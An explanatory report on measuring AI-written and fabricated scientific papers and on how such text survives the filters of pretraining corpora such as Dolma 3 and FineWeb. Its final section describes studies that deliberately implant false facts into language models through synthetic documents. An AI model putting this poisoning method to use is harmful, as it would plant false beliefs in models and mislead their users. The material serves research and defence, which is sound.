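ChatGPT's preference for the 21 words probably doesn't come from pretraining. Juzek and Ward found that the words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. They also found that a version of Meta's Llama 2 with post-training predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while a version without it predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly worse than human ones. If the preference comes from post-training, developers can change it with each new model, and a list of marker words will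 go out of date.

The next step is to turn word counts into a share of papers. Suppose that papers written with AI help use the marker words E times as often as they would without it, and that the literature as a whole uses them R times as often as one would expect without AI. The share of papers with AI help is then

(R − 1) / (E − 1)

If words like "underscore" are twice as common as expected across all papers and three times as common as expected in papers with AI help, then half of the papers had AI help. Every estimate of this kind relies on an assumption about the expected frequency, because nobody can observe how often people would use these words today if language models did not exist.

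### What the method finds in astronomy

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) tested this assumption more thoroughly than most. They counted words from three lists in the full text of 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026. The first list has 38 marker words. The other two are checks, and a method that detects AI writing from either of them is flawed. The control list has ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", that models aren't expected to favor. The null list has 15 ordinary hedges and intensifiers, such as "considerable", that were about as common before 2020 as the markers.

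The standard method, which measures the share of papers that contain a word at least once, failed this test. Using the marker words, it estimated that 47% of papers in 2025 were AI-assisted, but the control words gave 51% and the null words about the same. This happened because the median paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting avoided most of this error by counting how often each word occurs relative to the length of the text.

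They estimated the effect of AI help from 392 papers whose authors said they had used a language model. They tried three assumptions about the expected rate of the marker words. Use of these words was already rising slowly before 2020, and if that rise continued, 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help, with a statistical margin of plus or minus 8 percentage points. The other two assumptions, that the rise stopped in 2020 or that it followed the control words, gave higher figures, up to 80%. No variant gave less than 36%. The main estimate for the first half of 2026 was 87%.

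The 392 papers are a weak point because authors who disclose using a model may write differently from those who use one without saying so. If the disclosing authors use marker words at twice the rate of the others, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points. If they use them at half the rate, it falls by 4. The conclusion that AI help is common therefore seems safe, but the exact share is uncertain.

The method is also becoming less effective. In 2023, papers written with AI help used the marker words 3.5 times as often as expected, but by 2026 they used them only 1.5 times as often. "Delve" has been declining since 2024, when it became famous as a sign of ChatGPT, while "underscore" is still spreading.

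When the trace is fainter, an error in the expected rate changes the estimate more. In the example above, an R of 2 and an E of 3 gave an estimate of 50%. An R of 1.25 and an E of 1.5 give the same estimate. If people would really have used the words 10% more often than the researchers assumed, the estimate drops to 47% in the first case and to 37.5% in the second.

"AI help" here means that a model left a trace in the wording. Almost all the authors who disclosed AI help mentioned grammar, clarity or language editing. Saad and Ting say they used Claude to edit their own paper. They decided not to publish a probability for each paper because their method estimates the share of the literature written with AI help and can't be used to tell whether a particular author had it.

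### Marker words in retracted papers

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* uses a simpler control, comparing each marker with a more traditional word of similar meaning. Between 2022 and 2024, "delve" became about 15 times as common in the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in the Scopus database, while "investigate" rose by only 9%. But "highlight", the comparison word for "underscore", rose by 85%, perhaps because models also use it heavily.

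In the same study, 15.8% of the 1,657 retracted papers from 2024 had at least one of 12 marker words in the title or abstract, compared with 8.1% of about three million published papers. The study presents this as a starting point for further research, not as evidence that AI writing leads to retraction. Papers from 2024 that journals had already retracted are an unusual group, and many could have come from the same few paper mills or special issues, or from fields and countries where authors use models more for translation.

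Even if the difference is real, it is little help in finding bad papers. By these counts, journals had retracted about 1 in 940 papers with a marker word and 1 in 2,000 without one. Someone who investigated every paper with a marker word would read hundreds of papers for each retracted one and still miss 84% of the retracted papers.

### Document classifiers

A document classifier scores one text at a time. Developers train it on two kinds of text, such as human-written and machine-written abstracts, and it learns to give higher scores to texts that resemble the second kind. The user picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it.

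A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag. Raising the threshold for flagging a text usually increases specificity but lowers sensitivity.

Because of these errors, the share of papers that a classifier flags is not the share that a machine wrote. If the true share is p, the flagged papers consist of correct flags, which make up sensitivity × p of all papers, and false alarms, which make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

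true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 5% of a collection. The true share is then (0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.89, or about 4.5%, which is close to the flagged share. But if the specificity is actually 95%, the numerator is zero, and false alarms alone could account for every flag.

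The formula corrects a total but doesn't show which flags are wrong. Suppose machines wrote 100 of 10,000 papers, and the classifier flags 90 of those along with 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones. More than half of the 189 flagged papers are false alarms, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of the human-written papers.

Where machine writing is common, a much smaller share of flags are false alarms. Elazar and Antoniak found that Pangram flagged 23.3% of ordinary computer science abstracts from 2025. If Pangram had the made-up error rates in this example, about 25% of those abstracts would be machine-written, and only about 3% of the flags would be wrong. In a field where machine writing is rare, about half of the same tool's flags could be wrong.

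Fraud is harder to detect than AI writing. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. A classifier that used the frequencies of more than 100 types of word correctly identified 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and 68.0% of the unretracted ones. Fraudulent papers tended to have fewer adjectives, for example, which Markowitz attributes to a lack of real detail to describe.

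The classifier performs well above chance but would make a poor screening tool. If 1% of papers in a collection of 10,000 were fraudulent, it would flag about 75 of the 100 fraudulent papers and about 3,170 honest ones, so only 1 in 43 flagged papers would be fraudulent. The true error rates are also uncertain, because some of the unretracted papers may be undetected frauds.

### Why AI style is not a sign of falsehood

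A classifier's error rates depend on who wrote the text. Cabanac and colleagues showed this in 2021 with OpenAI's free GPT-2 detector, which they ran on abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and on several comparison sets. The table gives the share of each set that scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

| Abstracts | Number | Score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
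| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Same journal, earlier papers with a slower review | 50 | 16% |
| Applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts, translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Random Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

None of the 50 original mathematics abstracts got a high score from the detector, but ten did after two passes through Google Translate. Those scores were arguably correct, since a machine had chosen the words, but anyone who took them as a sign of fraud would have suspected honest authors because they had translated their work. The detector is old, and newer ones may be better at telling translation from generation. But authors now often use a general language model to translate and polish their papers, so the text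 comes from the kind of system that detectors are meant to find.

Determining whether a particular claim is false requires checking the claim itself. A perfect detector of AI writing would have missed the 2017 paper with "vegetative electron microscopy", which predates ChatGPT by five years, and would have flagged correct proofs among OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. Style and truth may still be related on average, since a careless author could be more likely to let a model write the whole paper.

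*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asked three OpenAI models to pick out the fabricated papers from a mix of 50 fabricated and 50 real ones. The models were right 45% to 67% of the time, little better than guessing.

### Checks of outside facts

Many statements in a paper can be checked against outside records. A cited work should be in a library or a database, a journal should have a publisher, and a DOI has a registration date. A checker extracts these items, looks them up and reports those that have no matching record. Problematic Paper Screener lists one such tool, bibCheck, hosted by a French research institute, which flags retracted and nonexistent references.

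A failed search is weak evidence that a reference is false, as İlter's corrected count showed. A record that contradicts the reference is much stronger evidence. Retraction Watch describes how Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, looked for two recent articles for a colleague and found different articles in the journal issues where they should have appeared. A missing database entry can't explain this, but a wrong volume or page number could, so she would still need to search for the titles elsewhere.

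Registration dates can also reveal a contradiction, as they did for the Zenodo records. Authors are harder to check because there is no complete register of researchers, and many real people have published only once.

Fraudsters sometimes "hijack" a journal by setting up a website under its name and charging authors to publish there. A search for the title still finds a real journal. The Problematic Paper Screener searches for papers that cite any of 39 hijacked titles. More than 2,300 papers match the *Turkish Journal of Computer and Mathematics Education*, for example. Like a list of phrases, this list covers only known cases.

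These checks come closer to testing truth than the other methods do, but they test only whether something exists. At least until the preprint server took down the bixonimania preprints, a checker would have found them there and passed the *Cureus* article that cited them. A paper with invented measurements would also pass if its references were real and copied correctly.

### Finding invented terms that nobody has reported

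None of these methods looks for invented terms as such. The Problematic Paper Screener lists at least one, "aneurysm cells", with a note that no such cell line exists, but someone who knew the subject had to notice it first. The phrase matches 579 papers, though some may just describe cells in an aneurysm.

A few researchers have tried to find bad phrases without a list. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, use SciBERT, a language model trained on 1.14 million scientific papers. Their program hides each token of a phrase in turn and has SciBERT assign a probability to the hidden token, given the words around it. For a phrase of N tokens, the score is the average of the logarithms:

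S = (1/N) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | all the other tokens)

The program flags a phrase if S is below −8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 3,000 per token. "Counterfeit consciousness" should score low because "counterfeit" rarely comes before "consciousness" in real papers. The program then searches a collection of real papers for the passage the plagiarist copied and tries to recover the original term. It succeeded for 23.67% of 300 test sentences, even though Maiti and colleagues supplied the right source document for each. They also made 60% of the test sentences themselves by swapping in synonyms.

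This approach can catch new tortured phrases, but it is less suited to terms that a language model invents. A model builds a term from words that are likely to occur together, so SciBERT may score a name like "resonance graph" as normal. It could also give a low score to a real but rare technical term.

*Mining tortured acronyms from the scientific literature*, by Clausse and colleagues, aims to classify every acronym in a paper as tortured or genuine. In their example, "Convolutional Brain Organisation (CNN)", software has paraphrased "neural network" but kept the original acronym. The mismatch is visible without a list of known tortured phrases, although some genuine acronyms don't match their English names either, such as SI for the International System of Units. An invented term with a matching acronym would not stand out.

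Methods that track rising words deliberately filter out new scientific vocabulary, and invented terms would be removed with it. Juzek and Ward excluded words whose rise could be explained by new science. Saad and Ting built a second list of markers from astronomy papers and kept only words that had spread in all eight branches of the field. This removed vocabulary about pulsar timing, which became common after a discovery in 2023. They also required a stable record of use before 2020, which no newly invented term can have. These filters make sense for measuring style, but a search for invented terms would have to start with the words they exclude.

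Software could search for invented terms by extracting the technical terms from every paper, recording when each first appeared, and counting how many independent groups had used it since. An expert would then review any term that still had no independent users after several years. Nobody seems to have built such a system, and it would face several obstacles.

The biggest obstacle to detecting invented terms is that many real terms are also rare. Roughly 870,000 of the acronyms that Barnett and Doubleday found occurred no more than ten times. If 1% of these referred to nothing, an expert would have to examine about 99 real terms for every invented one. A detection system would need further evidence to shorten the list, such as citations to nonexistent works in the paper that introduced the term.

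Independence is also hard to compute. A simple count of author groups would have found many users of "vegetative electron microscopy", so the software would have to detect shared text and shared translation errors. It would also need dates that uploaders can't falsify and the full text of the papers, but almost half of those that Destefanis and colleagues sampled were not freely available.

Finally, measuring the system's sensitivity and specificity would require a test set of invented terms from published papers, each confirmed by someone who knows the field, and legitimate terms of about the same age and rarity. Jung and Gonen's invented concepts would not work, because a search of the literature would find nothing on them. So far, there are too few confirmed cases, such as bixonimania, to build the test set.

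## What enters training corpora and what filters remove

Developers who build a pretraining corpus start with billions of documents, so they can't read each suspicious paper as an editor could. They use software to make almost all decisions about which documents to keep. Whether a fabricated paper reaches a model therefore depends on where developers collect text and what their filters remove.

### What one open corpus contains

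The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes the corpora it trains its models on. The latest, Dolma 3, succeeds the Dolma collection in which Jung and Gonen looked for their invented terms. The institute trained its Olmo 3 models on a selection of about six trillion tokens called Dolma 3 Mix. The models in *SwaFlow* (November 2026) learned from the same mix. The table shows the mix's composition according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

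| Source | Tokens | Share | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | December 2024 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% | December 2024 |
| Code | 409 billion | 6.9% | not stated |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% | September 2024 |
| arXiv papers | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | April 2023 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | March 2023 |

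Academic documents make up about 14% of the mix and were more likely to be included than web pages. The final mix has just over half as many web tokens as the team's pool of filtered web pages, and 83% as many PDF tokens as its pool of PDFs. The arXiv pool had only 21.4 billion tokens, so the mix apparently repeats the average arXiv paper more than twice.

Dolma 3's cutoff dates affect how much pseudo-scholarship it can contain. Its arXiv papers stop in April 2023, before most of the rise in hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues found. Its PDFs run to December 2024, late enough to include the bixonimania preprints, though nobody seems to have looked for them there.

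### How papers get into a corpus

Many authors write their papers in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting mathematics, and upload the source files to arXiv. arXiv offers these files for bulk download, so a developer can copy the collection without crawling the website. Researchers building *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus limited to openly licensed and public-domain text, downloaded the source files, converted each paper into a single web page and extracted the plain text.

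Bulk access is one reason that arXiv is better represented in training corpora than other preprint servers. LaTeX source also preserves mathematical notation, which software often garbles when it extracts text from a PDF. The Olmo team kept its arXiv papers mainly for this notation. Once someone has processed the collection, others can also reuse the result. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 came from the Proof-Pile-2 dataset, which in turn got them from RedPajama. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the arXiv papers used for the previous generation, OLMo 2, to RedPajama as well.

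arXiv papers are so common in training data that Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, left them out of their study. They asked models to propose hypotheses for recent preprints, and a model that had trained on a paper might have repeated its hypothesis from memory. They used bioRxiv, medRxiv, ChemRxiv and three social science servers instead. Papers on those servers can still enter a corpus as PDFs or web pages, but less reliably.

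This is fairly good news for data quality, since Zhao and colleagues found a much lower rate of hallucinated references on arXiv than on SSRN.

Biomedical papers come largely from PubMed Central, a US government archive of free full-text articles. *The Common Pile v0.1* includes PubMed Central and the openly licensed part of peS2o, a collection of papers from many fields. The version of peS2o it uses runs to October 2024.

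Other papers enter as PDFs that a crawler finds on the web. The Allen Institute's crawler started with academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. It did not bypass paywalls. A crawler with this policy can collect free papers of any quality, including most fabricated papers on open repositories, but it misses many journal papers behind paywalls.

Common Crawl also contains PDFs, though they make up only about 0.6% of the archive. It used to cut off files at one megabyte, which left a quarter of the PDFs in an early 2023 crawl incomplete. Hugging Face downloaded many of the incomplete files again for *FinePDFs* (2025), a corpus of three trillion tokens built from an initial pool of 1.29 billion PDFs. The most common sources of the English files include file-hosting services, government sites, arXiv, and the publishers APS, Copernicus and MDPI. arXiv papers can therefore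 also enter training corpora through Common Crawl, including papers posted after April 2023.

Ordinary web pages contain abstracts, full papers, blog posts and news stories about research. A false term can enter a corpus through these pages even if the corpus leaves out the paper that introduced it.

A collected paper may also lose some of its text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o and found a reference list in only three. Most hallucinated references would therefore not reach a model through peS2o unless the body of the paper also discusses the nonexistent work. A pipeline that transcribes whole PDFs would normally keep the list. Removing the references doesn't affect invented terms and data, which appear in the body.

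### What closed laboratories do not disclose

Much less is known about the models that most people use. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, point out that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, were released without their training data. They built FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, partly to make up for this. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, report that widely used models typically come with only broad information about their sources. The companies also don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store.

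An outsider can't look up whether a particular paper was in a commercial model's training data, how often it was repeated, or which filters it passed. Closed laboratories may have better filters than the public ones, or they may use much the same methods. Evidence from open corpora shows what is possible with known techniques, but not what a particular company did.

Open training data can at least be searched, although this takes a lot of computing power. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used a Swiss supercomputer to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens behind Apertus, an open family of models. Their index can be searched for exact and inexact matches. Snoswell and colleagues could only infer where the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3's training data came from. With the Apertus index, researchers could list every document in the indexed data that contains the phrase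 and then test whether Apertus had learned it.

### How much of Common Crawl is AI-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of Common Crawl pages that contain text a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, ran AI detectors on them, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained such text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

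AI text is more common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least central tiers account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

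| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

The figure for English pages is more relevant to many corpora than the overall one, because pipelines such as Dolma 3's keep only English web pages. But Dolma 3 ends in December 2024, when AI text was much less common than it is now, so a developer who uses the newest crawls will collect far more AI text.

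Research on the web may contain more AI text than the low rate on .edu sites suggests. Many .edu pages describe courses or departments, and much of the research literature is elsewhere. arXiv and Zenodo are .org sites, and SSRN and Medium are .com sites. The study also sampled web pages, not PDFs.

These percentages describe the archive before filtering, and nobody seems to have measured how filters change them. Spam filters and deduplication may remove a lot of low-effort machine text, but a quality classifier could favor pages that read like a chatbot's answers. The percentages also don't measure how much of the text is false. An accurate product page that a company tidied up with a model counts as much as a site full of invented medical information.

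### One page on its way through a pipeline

Developers run collected text through a series of filters before training. The first Medium posts about bixonimania are a good example because they appeared in March 2024, within the period that Dolma 3 covers. It isn't known whether Common Crawl copied them, but any post it did copy would have gone through the following steps.

A program first extracts the text, leaving out the page's code and menus. This is easy for a blog post but hard for a PDF, which stores instructions for drawing characters on a page rather than sentences. Software that reads the characters in the wrong order can join unrelated words, as apparently happened with "vegetative electron microscopy". Newer software avoids many of these errors by having a model transcribe an image of each page, but the model can make things up. Hugging Face found that on about 0.1% of pages, which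 were blank or mostly pictures, its transcription model invented fluent text. For one page of decorative handwriting, it wrote three paragraphs about the interconnectedness of modern society. The team could find these passages because they always began with "The", though more varied ones would have been harder to find. A second model checked the pages before the team removed them.

The Dolma 3 pipeline next applies simple rules to drop pages from known spam and adult sites and pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. It then uses a small classifier to identify each page's language and discards everything that isn't English. These steps reduced 252.6 billion pages to 38.8 billion, but a fluent English post about sore eyelids would probably pass them.

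The pipeline then removes duplicates in three stages:

1. It deletes exact copies, which left 12.8 billion pages.
2. It computes short fingerprints of each page's wording, groups pages whose fingerprints largely match, and keeps the most recently crawled page from each group. This left 9.8 billion.
3. It cuts long passages that recur across the collection, such as standard footers, while keeping at least one copy of each. This left 9.7 billion pages and removed 14% of the remaining text.

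Deduplication limits how often a false claim appears in the training data, but only if the copies are alike. If 40 websites had copied the bixonimania post word for word, the corpus would keep one copy, but 40 posts that described the disease in different words would all remain. Keeping the most recent copy of a page could also help a little if the publisher has since added a retraction notice.

Finally, a classifier gives each page a quality score, and the developers use more of the text that scores well. The Olmo team trained its classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from four collections of good examples. Three of them, OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M, consist largely of text that chatbots wrote. The fourth, ELI5, contains Reddit explanations written for laypeople. A page that reads like a helpful answer is likely to score well, and that includes a clear description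 of the symptoms and causes of a disease that doesn't exist.

Learned filters can be very strict. *OLMo-Detect* reports that DCLM-Baseline, another open web corpus, keeps only the top 10% of pages by this kind of score. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learned filters of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu remove about 90% of the data.

A paper seems more likely to survive filtering as a PDF than as a web page. The Dolma 3 pipeline kept 108 million of 238 million PDFs (45%), compared with about 4% of web pages. Much of the difference comes from duplicates, which were far more common on the web. But the team describes a quality score only for the web pages. For the PDFs, it removed spam, private information and badly formatted files, then sorted the rest by topic.

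Hugging Face published the instructions it used to create quality classifiers for PDFs. A large model used them to score about 300,000 samples, and the team trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores. None of the sets of instructions includes truth as a criterion. One set puts research papers in the middle of a scale from spam to well-explained instructional text, and another gives its top score to material such as "advanced academic research".

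The scoring also covered only the first 2,048 tokens of a document and, for longer documents, the last 2,048. In a long paper, an open admission of fabrication like the one in the bixonimania preprints could fall between the two samples.

### A test with deliberately wrong text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether public pipelines remove false text. They collected material from an online service that generates fluent text with deliberate errors to interfere with AI training. One sample describes a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Three annotators checked 158 of the documents and found false claims, broken logic or similar defects in 69.6% of them.

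The researchers then used public descriptions to rebuild the pipelines for DCLM, FineWeb and C4, an older corpus from Google. The table shows how much of each kind of text the pipelines kept.

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately defective text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
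| Pages already in FineWeb | 1.2% | 84.8% | 79.6% |

The defective text survived FineWeb less often than ordinary English web pages and survived C4 about as often, assuming all the web pages that survived were in English. On that assumption, about 31% of the English pages survived FineWeb and 54% survived C4. The defective text survived both pipelines more often than ordinary web pages overall, but only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, and the pipelines remove the rest because of their language.

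Most of the defective text resembles technical documentation, and FineWeb removed an even larger share of genuine documentation, so its lower survival rate doesn't mean that it detected the errors. DCLM let through almost none of the defective text, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the pages that FineWeb had already accepted.

Learned classifiers did not separate the two kinds of text either. A FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value on a scale up to 5, gave the defective text an average of 1.21 and ordinary FineWeb text 1.14. Both averages are low. The Apertus developers, for example, used only pages that scored at least 2. DCLM's classifier, run alone, put 42.6% of the defective text above its threshold but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

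Zhang and colleagues also tested computer code from the same service. Before filtering, 66.5% of the documents had defects, compared with 65.2% of those that remained afterwards.

In two crawls from 2025, Common Crawl stored 36 pages from a website that generates endless nonsense to waste crawlers' time. Researchers searched the text from those crawls in FineWeb, a published corpus, and found one of the 36 pages, made up of random recombinations of real prose, among more than 443 million documents.

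The public filters in these tests assess the form of a text and do not check whether it is true. None of the test material was a research paper, so the survival rates can't be used to predict how many fabricated papers pass the filters.

### Date cutoffs and trusted sources

A developer could avoid nearly all AI-written papers by using only text from before ChatGPT's release. No major developer seems to have announced such a rule for a whole corpus. The arXiv and Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 stops in spring 2023, but apparently only because the team reused older datasets.

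A date cutoff would exclude all later research, good and bad, so the model would have to look up anything newer. It would also leave in older errors such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

A cutoff also can't rely on stated publication dates, as the backdated Zenodo records show. The date a crawler copied a page is much harder to fake. Visokay and colleagues rely on crawl dates when they treat Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022 as nearly free of AI text.

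Another option is to collect only from trusted sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* uses only selected sources, but its creators chose them for their licenses, not their accuracy, so it leaves out arXiv papers with more restrictive licenses. A list based on reputation would lose good work from small journals, personal websites and new repositories.

Trusted sources also contain false text, such as the *Cureus* article on bixonimania and the hallucinated citations in PubMed Central. Link popularity cannot replace a person's judgment of a site, because the most central tier of the web includes platforms like Wix, where anyone can publish.

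Some good sources are becoming unavailable because their owners don't want AI companies to use them. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report that the Apertus developers removed data from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Sites that publish fabricated papers have little reason to opt out, so respecting these choices could leave a corpus with a larger share of weak sources, even if it is right to do so.

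### Removing AI-written or retracted papers

AI detectors could remove machine-written text regardless of its date or source. Neither the Dolma 3 pipeline nor the FinePDFs pipeline uses one, and no developer seems to have published results from filtering a pretraining corpus this way.

How much human-written text a filter removes depends on the detector it uses. The free detector that Visokay and colleagues relied on most wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. On a pool as large as Dolma 3's, even the lower rate would remove hundreds of millions of human-written pages. A newer commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, but the company charges by the word, so running it on trillions of tokens would be expensive.

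Even a detector of AI-generated text that made no mistakes would remove many sound papers whose authors used a language model only for editing. Based on Saad and Ting's estimate, it would reject about half of the astronomy papers from 2025. It would also keep any false paper that a person wrote without help.

Retraction lists are more precise. A developer could use the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes, to find and remove retracted papers from a corpus. The builders of peS2o apparently didn't do this. Gracia searched the corpus for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, or one in three. In health and biology, the share of retracted papers in the corpus was almost half. For 115 of the 145 papers examined more closely, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

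The count seems fairly reliable, though the first check of the matching method missed Gracia's target. A second check found 145 correct matches out of 150. An AI model did the reading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. Information about which papers have been retracted is easy to obtain in any case. OpenAlex, one of the databases that Zhao and colleagues searched, correctly marks 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample.

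Removing retracted papers would discard little good text. Among the papers that matched, the notices, some of which gave several reasons, cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Another 11% involved plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. The content of these papers may be correct, but it usually also exists in another paper. Gracia suggests that developers could also keep such papers and attach the retraction notice.

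The main weakness of a retraction list is that it includes only papers somebody has already caught. A developer building a corpus in 2023 could not have used one to exclude the wastewater paper containing "vegetative electron microscopy", because Springer Nature had not yet retracted it. Most papers with one or two hallucinated references will probably never be retracted.

### Checking the claims themselves

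The most direct remedy would be to check each claim against a knowledge base, a structured collection of accepted facts. None of the open pipelines described here does this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify factual claims, but their results show that this is hard to automate. They gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators and compared the models' labels with the human ones. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 among themselves.

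Checking text against a knowledge base would also remove some true claims. A strict check, which removed any claim missing from the knowledge base, would reject new discoveries along with invented diseases such as bixonimania. A looser check, which removed only text that contradicts a known fact, would keep both, because the knowledge base doesn't list bixonimania as fake. The method would work best on false statements about well-known subjects, where a corpus already contains plenty of correct text.

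Developers can instead have a model read each paper and score its quality. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes doing this with arXiv papers. A small model first rejected the clearly defective ones, leaving about 1.8 million. Quality scoring then removed about four out of five of these, leaving 356,000. The pipeline also removes errata, along with empty and malformed documents, so a model could train on a faulty paper without ever seeing its correction.

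A high score is doubtful evidence that a paper is true. In the *BadScientist* test, OpenAI's models did little better than chance at identifying fabricated papers. Model judges may also favor machine-written work. When Bao and colleagues asked two models to rate hypotheses for novelty, both rated those from language models higher than those from the papers' own authors. DeepSeek-R1 gave the language models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Experts' ratings did not support this preference.

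Checking only whether cited works exist is more practical, since it requires a database search and no judgment about the science. But current tools raise too many false alarms to serve as a filter. At the error rate Badalova and Mayr found for RefChecker in their test, dropping every paper with a flagged reference would remove nearly all papers with long reference lists.

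## How a model learns a concept that exists only in false documents

Public filters mostly assess a document's form, so some false papers will get into a training corpus. GPT-3's completions of "vegetative electron microscopy" suggest that a model can learn something from very few such papers, but they don't show how much it learns. The model might only be able to finish the phrase, or it might also recommend the technique to a student who wants to image a cell wall.

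### Four depths of absorption

A model can do at least four things with a false concept, and each needs a different test.

| What the model does | Test | What it would look like for bixonimania | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a memorized phrase | Give it the words that precede the phrase in a false document and compare possible continuations | It finishes a sentence from one of the preprints | The phrase may already occur earlier in the prompt |
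| Recognizes the term | Ask for details that only the false documents contain, and ask the same about made-up terms that nobody published | It names the preprint's invented lead author | The term itself may suggest the details |
| Asserts that it is real | Ask in several wordings whether it exists | It answers that the disease is real | Some models say yes to many invented terms |
| Reasons from it | Set a task that the concept bears on, without naming the concept | It suggests the disease to someone with sore eyes and long screen hours | The model may have looked the answer up |

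The depths don't always build on one another. Jung and Gonen's models answered as if invented concepts existed, even though their training data didn't mention them, so a "yes" alone isn't evidence of learning. A model could also complete a sentence word for word and still answer, when asked directly, that it knows of no such technique. The completion test that Snoswell and colleagues ran on GPT-3 tested only the first depth. Osmanovic Thunström's conversation about eye symptoms would have tested the fourth if the chatbot had been unable to search the web.

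### What one exposure does

In an early controlled study of how models learn facts during pretraining, Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data of an open model and tracked the probability it assigned to the facts in them. Each exposure raised the probability a little, but it fell again as training moved on to other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. Models forgot the facts faster when they had seen exact duplicates of a passage than when they had seen paraphrases.

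The spacing of the exposures matters as well as their number. Suppose, to simplify, that each exposure adds 10 points to a score for how well the model has learned a term, and that half of the accumulated score fades before the next exposure. The score after each exposure is 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it never passes 20. If 90% fades between exposures, the score levels off at about 11, however many exposures there are. A term that occurs in two dozen papers scattered through trillions of tokens is more like the second example.

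Chang and colleagues measured recall and simple generalization. Later work asked whether a model that has learned a false fact also uses it.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough tests so far. They used synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. A language model then listed types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), generated ideas for specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them.

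In the main runs, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, along with a marker at the start of each false document, kept the model from bringing up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. They tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

- Events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
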